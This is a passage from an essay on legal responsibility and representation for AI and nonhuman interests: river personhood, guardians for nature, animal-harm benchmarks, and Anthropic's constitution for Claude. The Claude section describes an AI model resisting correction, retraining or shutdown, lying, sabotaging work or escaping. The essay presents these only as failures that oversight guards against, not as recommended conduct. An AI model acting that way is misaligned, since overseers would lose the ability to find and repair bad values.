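All these laws assume that software cannot be held responsible for the harm it causes. In a February 2017 resolution on robotics, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider several ways to compensate victims, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. It also suggested that the most advanced robots might, in the long run, become "electronic persons" liable for the damage they cause, an alternative that Buongiorno and Chiaramonte favour.

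In 2018, more than 150 specialists in AI, robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter opposing the European Parliament's proposal to consider legal personhood for robots. They thought the Parliament had overestimated robots, partly under the influence of science fiction. They also examined three legal models. If a robot had the status of a natural person, it would acquire rights to things like dignity and pay, which could conflict with human rights. If it had the status of a company, it would need humans to represent and direct it. Under a trust model, a human would still be ultimately responsible.

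The argument about companies is the strongest of these because it shows that creating a new legal person would not remove the need for the existing ones. The argument about natural persons is weaker because the law can grant a narrow status with few rights, as it does for companies, which can own buildings but cannot marry.

By October 2020 the Parliament had changed its position, and a resolution on liability stated that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience, and that their only task is to serve humanity. The resolution presents this legal choice, factual claim and statement of purpose as if each supported the others.

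Some American states have passed laws against AI personhood. Idaho's 2022 law also denies personhood to animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects. Utah followed in 2024 with a longer list that includes bodies of water, plants and the weather. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would declare every AI system "nonsentient" and forbid it to marry, own property or serve as a company officer. It would also hold owners, users and developers liable for harm their systems cause.

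One reason for such laws is to keep owners liable. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in 2017 that people could use electronic persons to shield themselves from liability. A company could give its riskiest work to an electronic person with hardly any money, so that victims who won their cases would collect nothing. Companies already do something similar with subsidiaries. This reason would apply even if an AI system were wiser and kinder than its owner, so it doesn't depend on human superiority.

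The other reason is the claim that AI has no conscience or feelings. This may well be true of today's systems, but it does not settle who can be a legal person. A limited company has no feelings either, and it is a legal person. Ohio's legislators can decide who pays for a crash, but their vote does not determine whether a system is sentient. If researchers found good evidence that some AI system could suffer, the declaration in the bill would be false, but its rules on liability would be as sensible as before. The state could then protect the system from cruelty, as it protects dogs, without making it pay for damage.

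Neither reason explains why Idaho and Utah list AI with rivers and animals among the things that cannot be legal persons. Denying a river personhood isn't needed to protect people from its owner. The lists respond to campaigns for legal rights for nature. They come closer than any other text discussed here to limiting legal personhood to humans, but companies are still legal persons in both states.

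A ban on AI personhood may also be easy to avoid. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that American law already allows someone to set up a company whose founding agreement obliges it to follow a program's decisions, and then to resign as its last member. The program would in effect control a legal person, the company, without being one itself. A rule against AI officers, like Ohio's, would make this harder. A simpler rule would require every company to have a human who can answer for it.

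### One text for people and ecosystems

The 193 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. The Recommendation asks governments to ensure that people can always attribute ethical and legal responsibility for an AI system to "physical persons or to existing legal entities", and not to give AI legal personality. It says that people may rely on a system because it works well, but they remain responsible for that choice, and as a rule they should not leave life-and-death decisions to software.

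The same document makes the flourishing of the environment and ecosystems one of its four basic values, alongside human rights and dignity. It says that AI developers should prefer methods that use less energy and data, and that people should not use AI where it would disproportionately harm the environment. It also warns against uses of AI that threaten the coexistence of humans, other living beings and nature.

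UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence evidently treats holding people responsible as compatible with caring about more than people. It is less clear about why ecosystems matter. It calls them a necessity if humanity and other living beings are to enjoy the benefits of AI, which makes ecosystems a means but counts other living beings among those who benefit. This position would not satisfy a follower of Taylor, but it is also incompatible with strict anthropocentrism.

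The Recommendation is not legally binding and is vague about the powers of overseers. It extends oversight from individual supervisors to the public, which addresses the complaint that a lone operator cannot change the goal her employer has set. But it gives neither the operator nor the public a way to stop the system. It also offers no guidance for when the hospital needs the water that the fish are in.

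### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Companies also write such rules. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, its family of language models, which it trains them to follow. Claude is supposed to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight, including Anthropic's ability to correct, retrain or shut down its models through its official procedures. Claude may object openly and refuse to take part in work it judges wrong, but it must not lie, sabotage the work or try to escape. This puts Claude in roughly the same position as the human assistants in the die experiments who turned down a bonus rather than cheat.

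Anthropic sets this priority because training is unreliable. A model could end up with bad values without anyone noticing, including the model itself, and researchers do not yet have good ways to check.

| | The model accepts correction | The model resists correction |
|---|---|---|
| **Its values are good** | Some loss, when people correct it wrongly | Things may go well, but only by luck |
| **Its values are bad** | People can find the fault and repair it | Possibly a disaster |

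Accepting correction is the safer policy as long as nobody can tell which row a model is in. Anthropic adds that its authority comes from current laws and norms, which make it responsible for training and overseeing Claude, and not from "any special virtue or wisdom".

The case for oversight does not depend on human superiority, and it would be the same if Claude's interests counted as much as a person's. Hospitals supervise new surgeons, whose lives are worth as much as anyone else's, because no one knows yet how well they operate. The constitution calls Claude's moral status deeply uncertain and treats it as a serious question, and it includes the interests of nonhuman moral patients among the things Claude should weigh.

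Unlike a surgeon at a hospital, though, Claude cannot resign, and its developer can rewrite its values. If Claude is a moral patient, retraining it might wrong it, and the argument from uncertainty shows only that retraining could be worth doing even if it does. Anthropic acknowledges some of this. It writes that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI more cautiously and under less commercial pressure, and that it takes full responsibility for its actions anyway. That is easy to say in a document that Anthropic wrote and can revise, and that no regulator enforces. Anthropic would also bear much of the cost if Claude turned out to be a moral patient.

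The justification is also temporary. Anthropic wants people in charge of AI until there are better ways to establish whether a model deserves trust, and it expects to allow more autonomy as those ways develop. Someone who believed in human superiority would want people in charge permanently. The constitution mostly leaves it to Anthropic, which sells the model, to judge when the evidence is good enough.

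## People appointed to speak for nonhuman interests

The laws on AI oversight do not assign anyone to ask questions on behalf of salmon. Courts have long appointed guardians to speak for adults who can no longer manage their own affairs, and a guardian must act in that person's interests.

In *Should Trees Have Standing?* (1972), Christopher Stone, a law professor at the University of Southern California, proposed guardians for forests, rivers and oceans. He accepted that people could still cut down trees that had rights, pointing out that human beings have rights too and American states could still execute them.

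### What a river lacks in court

Stone counted something as a holder of legal rights if it could start a legal action, the court had to consider injury to it, and any remedy went to its benefit. He illustrated this with two imaginary societies that allow slavery. In one, if someone beats a slave, the master can sue for the fall in the slave's market value. In the other, the slave can sue for his own pain. Both laws discourage beatings, but the slave's suffering counts only under the second. Stone thought American law treated rivers like the slave in the first society.

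Letting a guardian sue for the full damage to a stream can change what a polluter does. In Stone's example, a factory does $10,000 of damage a year to a stream, but the landowners who sue lose only $3,000. Suppose cleaning up would cost $5,000 (a figure Stone did not give). If only the landowners can sue, it is cheaper for the factory to pay them and keep polluting. If a guardian can claim the full $10,000 and spend it on restoring the stream, the factory saves money by cleaning up.

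Stone complained that even William Douglas, the Supreme Court justice most sympathetic to conservation, had judged a proposed dam partly by the fishing profits it would destroy, about $12 million a year. Douglas soon changed his view. In 1972, when the Court ruled that the Sierra Club, a conservation group, had no standing to challenge a development in a California valley, he dissented and argued that the valley itself should be able to sue. He cited Stone's article, according to the Eco Jurisprudence Monitor.

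Stone's guardian could inspect the land, monitor pollution, speak at hearings and go to court, and a judge could replace a guardian who had a conflict of interest. The guardian would not always win. Stone imagined a nuclear plant that saves a million homes a dollar each per year but warms the sea enough to kill a rare kind of sea urchin. Cooling the water would use up the saving. He suggested the plant might establish a colony of urchins elsewhere. If a court had to put a price on such a loss, he wanted it to err on the high side, because people keep discovering they have done more damage than they expected.

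In a footnote, Stone mentioned computers as another possible holder of rights, an idea that some American states have since ruled out.

### The Whanganui River

New Zealand's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* makes the Whanganui River, on the North Island, a legal person called Te Awa Tupua. In the Act, the Crown acknowledges that the idea rests on the customary law and knowledge of Whanganui Iwi, the tribes of the river, although the result resembles Stone's proposal.

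Gerrard Albert, who chaired the tribes' trust, explained that understanding in Waatea News' *River people offer new way to see the world* (2017). He recalled that twenty years earlier, the river's women elders had told the Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims against the Crown, that the river was *te hā*, the essence of the people. The Act includes a Whanganui saying, "I am the River and the River is me", and explains it as a connection that the tribes cannot give up and a responsibility they have to the river. *Ruruku Whakatupua*, the agreement that the tribes and the Crown signed in 2014, describes ties from the river to the people and from the people to the river.

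This view concerns one river and the people, descended from particular ancestors, who defended it for generations. It is not a general theory about things or an early version of posthumanism. The people petitioned Parliament from the nineteenth century onwards, and between 1938 and 1962 they fought one of the longest cases in New Zealand's legal history. They had to present the case as a claim to own the riverbed because English law could not deal with the river as a whole. On this view, even "nonhuman interest" describes the river poorly, because the term separates it from its people.

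Two people share the office of Te Pou Tupua, the river's "human face". The tribes with interests in the river nominate one, a government minister nominates the other, and the nominators jointly appoint both. The first two were Tariana Turia, a former member of Parliament, and Turama Hawira, an educator. According to the Whanganui Chronicle, they act as one and represent neither the Crown nor the tribes.

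The Whanganui River's two representatives speak for it, act as landowner for much of the riverbed formerly owned by the Crown, and administer a fund. *Turia appointed human face of Whanganui River* (Waatea News, 2017) put the fund at 30 million New Zealand dollars. Officials who make decisions affecting the river under certain laws must take account of its status and values, and state in their written decisions how they did so. The representatives must report to the tribes, and the Auditor-General audits them. They are not personally liable for good-faith mistakes.

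The people appointed to speak for a New Zealand river that is a legal person have less power than that status suggests. Nobody needs their consent to take, dam or divert the river's water, though they may have a say over the use of its bed. When someone applies for a permit to use the water, the authority may treat them as an affected party, but it does not have to. *New Zealand river gets legal status as a person* (Vinnell, 2017) incorrectly reported that they would have to approve any decision about using the river.

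The Tongariro power scheme diverts the Whanganui River's headwaters. In the Act, the Crown admits that it set up the scheme without consulting Whanganui Iwi, that they consider the diversion contrary to their customary law, and that it remains a serious grievance for them. But the Act leaves existing permits in force. It also gives Genesis Energy, which runs the scheme, one of up to 17 seats on the group that writes a strategy for the river's health.

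Simon (2026), in *The limits of legal personhood*, argues that Te Awa Tupua will be only "a bicultural compromise" unless it becomes a way for Māori to exercise real authority over their ancestral lands and waters. Simon cares about who governs the water as well as whether it is clean.

Raffaele Sindoni, a doctoral student at Yale, has interviewed about 40 people about how the Act works, including tribal leaders, farmers, councillors and foresters. Te Ao Māori News' *Yale researcher studies impact of Whanganui River's legal personhood* (2026) reports his early finding that the main effect so far is a slow change in how people relate to the river. Some local officials are reconsidering what they owe it, and some farmers are rethinking how they use their land, not always willingly. Sheena Maru, who chaired the tribes' trust after Albert, said in Waatea News' *Kaitiaki give voice to Whanganui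 awa* (2021) that having people to speak for the river was changing how others saw it. Both accounts describe changes in attitude, and neither shows that the river has more water or cleaner water.

### A speaker in the boardroom

Organisations can adopt the Dutch Zoöp model without any new law. Its name combines "cooperation" with *zoë*, the Greek word for life. An organisation that becomes a zoöp accepts a "Speaker for the Living", who attends board meetings as an observer and adviser on behalf of the other living things its work affects. It also commits to examining and improving conditions for them in a yearly cycle. The Nieuwe Instituut, a museum of architecture and design in Rotterdam, became the first zoöp in 2022.

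A speaker has less power than the guardian Stone wanted, because she is an observer who cannot vote or sue. But she is present when the board decides what it wants, while a guardian usually goes to court after somebody has made a plan. At the dam, she would have attended the meeting where the managers chose the program's goal.

The obvious weakness is that participation is voluntary. A museum with a garden can help insects at little cost, but a utility that would lose a night's revenue by heeding an objection is less likely to invite someone in to make one.

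### The robot and the starfish

People sometimes protect one animal by killing another. The crown-of-thorns starfish eats coral, and a large outbreak can strip a reef. Stellinga and colleagues give COTSbot, a drone that kills these starfish, as an example of AI managing nature. The roboticists Matthew Dunbabin and Feras Dayoub of Queensland University of Technology developed it in the mid-2010s. It travels just above the reef while its software searches camera images for starfish. When it finds one, it extends an arm and injects the starfish with bile salts. Its designers expected it to work for up to eight hours at a time and to give more than 200 injections.

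For the first trials on live starfish, Dunbabin planned to have a person confirm every identification before the robot could give a lethal injection. Later, the robot was to inject without approval when it was confident and take a photograph when it was unsure. A person would review only these uncertain cases afterwards and correct the software. A smaller successor, RangerBot, appeared in 2018, but the starfish control programme has continued to rely mainly on divers with injection guns.

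The person who confirms a target decides only whether it is a crown-of-thorns starfish. This check is useful because a mistake kills some other creature, but it doesn't explain why this starfish should die. The reef's managers can explain that. They aim to reduce the starfish to a density at which coral grows faster than the starfish eat it, not to exterminate them.

Stellinga and colleagues call the starfish "invasive", but it is native to the reef. An invasive species does not belong there, whereas unusual numbers of a native one suggest that something else has gone wrong. Researchers suspect that fertiliser runoff from farms feeds the larvae and that fishing removes the adults' predators. Someone appointed to speak for the starfish would therefore blame the farms, and the coral's representative could reply that the coral will die before the farmers change their methods.

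An advocate for the starfish and an advocate for the coral would each have a case. A starfish has no brain and probably cannot suffer, but on Paul Taylor's view both it and the coral have a good of their own. A single representative for nature could not settle the conflict between them, and neither could the robot.

### Animals in tests of language models

Most AI systems affect animals less directly, for example through the advice they give. In 2025, Arturs Kanepajs and colleagues built AnimalHarmBench, a test with 1,850 questions taken from Reddit post titles and 2,500 artificial ones pairing 50 kinds of animal with 50 situations. Language models judged whether each answer was likely to increase or reduce harm to animals. Scores differed significantly between the tested models and between kinds of animal.

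Also in 2025, Monika Jotautaitė, Lucius Caviola and colleagues tested whether models discriminate by species. The models reliably recognised discriminatory statements but rarely condemned them. When asked to write texts, they often made harm to farmed animals seem normal but refused to do the same for other animals. Many people make the same distinction, and the models learned from what people write.

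Companies have replaced most of these models, so the scores may be out of date. Using models as judges is a more lasting problem, because a judge trained on the same kind of writing may share the blind spot it is supposed to detect. Somebody also has to decide what counts as harm in questions such as how to get rats out of a nursery.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists "non-human welfare" in an appendix, among examples for companies to consider when they look for systemic risks in their most capable models. It is not one of the four risks that every company following this part of the code must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signing the code is voluntary. Mentioning non-human welfare still goes further than the AI Act's article on human oversight.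 But the code appoints nobody to ask a company what it did about animals, so a company could consider them briefly and do nothing more.

### Kin and not wards

In all these arrangements, a person represents something that AI or industry might harm. "Making Kin with the Machines" (2018), by Jason Edward Lewis, Noelani Arista, Archer Pechawis and Suzanne Kite, asks instead what people owe to the AI and to everything it is made from. They draw on Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota thought, while warning that there is no single Indigenous view, and ask whether people could bring AI into their circle of relations rather than treat it as a tool or a slave.

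In the Lakota thought that Kite describes, people can have relations with stones, and a computer is made of metals and minerals from the ground. Good relations with a machine therefore begin with how people treat the places its materials come from. On this account, the damage from mining lithium is part of what is wrong with the machine itself.

Kinship adds to people's responsibilities because relatives have duties to one another, and the essay gives a company no grounds for passing its own duties on to the machine. But kinship depends on communities that share an understanding of what relatives owe one another, so a utility would not take on any of those duties just by calling its scheduling program "family".

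### Misreading, capture and the human voice

To show that a guardian can know what a river needs, Stone said he could tell when his lawn needed water because the grass turned yellow and lost its springiness. He thought this was easier than telling what "the United States" wants when its lawyers decide whether to appeal. Lawyers do often speak for clients whose needs are less obvious than a lawn's, but a lawn is an easy case because it is small and nearly everything on it needs the same thing. Stone admitted in a footnote that the larger the thing a guardian represents, the less sure anyone can be of what it needs, and the starfish and the coral show why. Narrowing the guardian's task helps. A biologist can say with some confidence that salmon need wet gravel, but with much less confidence what is best for a whole valley.

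Guardians may also serve interests other than those they were appointed to represent. Stone distrusted government departments as guardians because they have other goals to balance, and he cited a newspaper's complaint that Californian water boards gave five of their seven seats to water users. Even a group that wants a species to thrive can have a conflict of interest. An anglers' club would be an energetic guardian for salmon, but it would want them to be plentiful so that its members could catch them.

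Stone saw that guardians are especially hard to supervise because no human client watches them out of self-interest. He suggested that the attorney general supervise them, as with charities. The Whanganui arrangement seems better because the representatives must also report to tribes who have cared about the river for centuries and would notice neglect, though few rivers outside Indigenous territories have a community like that.

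The last objection is that a guardian brings anthropocentrism back, because a human still does all the speaking. Buongiorno and Chiaramonte credit Stone with asking how to give nature a legal voice without assuming that its interests are the same as ours. Having a human speak is anthropocentric only in the harmless sense that people judge from a human standpoint. It becomes harmful if the guardian can win only by showing that people lose something. Douglas's first dam case had this fault, because the fish entered the argument as lost profits. A fair test is whether the guardian could win a case in which no human stood to gain.

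Legal personhood may also be anthropocentric in its form. In February 2026 a bill to make whales legal persons in New Zealand was waiting in the ballot for parliamentary time. In Te Ao Māori News' *Ngātiwai push for whale personhood, aligning laws with whakapapa* (2026), Aperahama Edwards, who chairs the trust board of the Ngātiwai tribe, explained in Māori that his people see the whale as more than a person, but ask for personhood because it is the highest status in Pākehā (European New Zealand) law. Edwards clearly does not believe that humans rank highest, and is using the category with the most force in court. Shane Jones, the fisheries minister, opposed the bill and wanted to let whales stay whales. He had turned against legal personhood after it affected mining plans at Taranaki, a mountain that already has the status, which suggests that the status has at least some effect.

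### A guardian at the dam

Suppose a law gives the salmon below the dam a guardian. The environment ministry and a council of people who live along the river jointly appoint a fisheries biologist to the role, and the utility pays for her work but cannot dismiss her. She may read the AI agent's agenda and records, put a camera on the gravel banks, demand written reasons and go to court.

A fisheries biologist appointed to speak for the salmon would probably have prevented the stranding. Anyone who reads "earn as much as possible from the water" with salmon in mind will ask what happens to them when the flow drops, and she would know the answer. If the utility ignored her and the fish died, there would be an inquiry even if no angler complained, and the managers would have to answer to someone acting on the salmon's behalf. Any damages would pay for restoring the river.

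The same people would be responsible for the stranding, possibly along with the guardian. She too would have something to explain if she read the agenda and did not notice that it omitted the fish. The utility would be tempted to argue that a schedule she did not oppose must have been acceptable, which would make her a new moral crumple zone. The law should therefore state that her failure to object does not excuse anyone.

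The salmon's guardian should not have a veto at night. If a hospital loses power, the duty manager has to decide within minutes whether to let the river's flow fall, and a guardian who represents only the salmon is the wrong person to weigh them against patients. But she can require the manager to write down the reasons by morning, as officials in New Zealand must record how they took account of the Whanganui River. If the same emergency happens every time electricity is expensive, she can use those records to show it.

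The salmon's guardian speaks only for the salmon. On the morning after the stranding, herons on the gravel banks ate the stranded fish. A guardian for the whole river would have to consider the herons too, and might conclude that a few stranded fish each autumn are part of a healthy river. The two guardians could disagree in good faith, and somebody would have to decide between them and give reasons.
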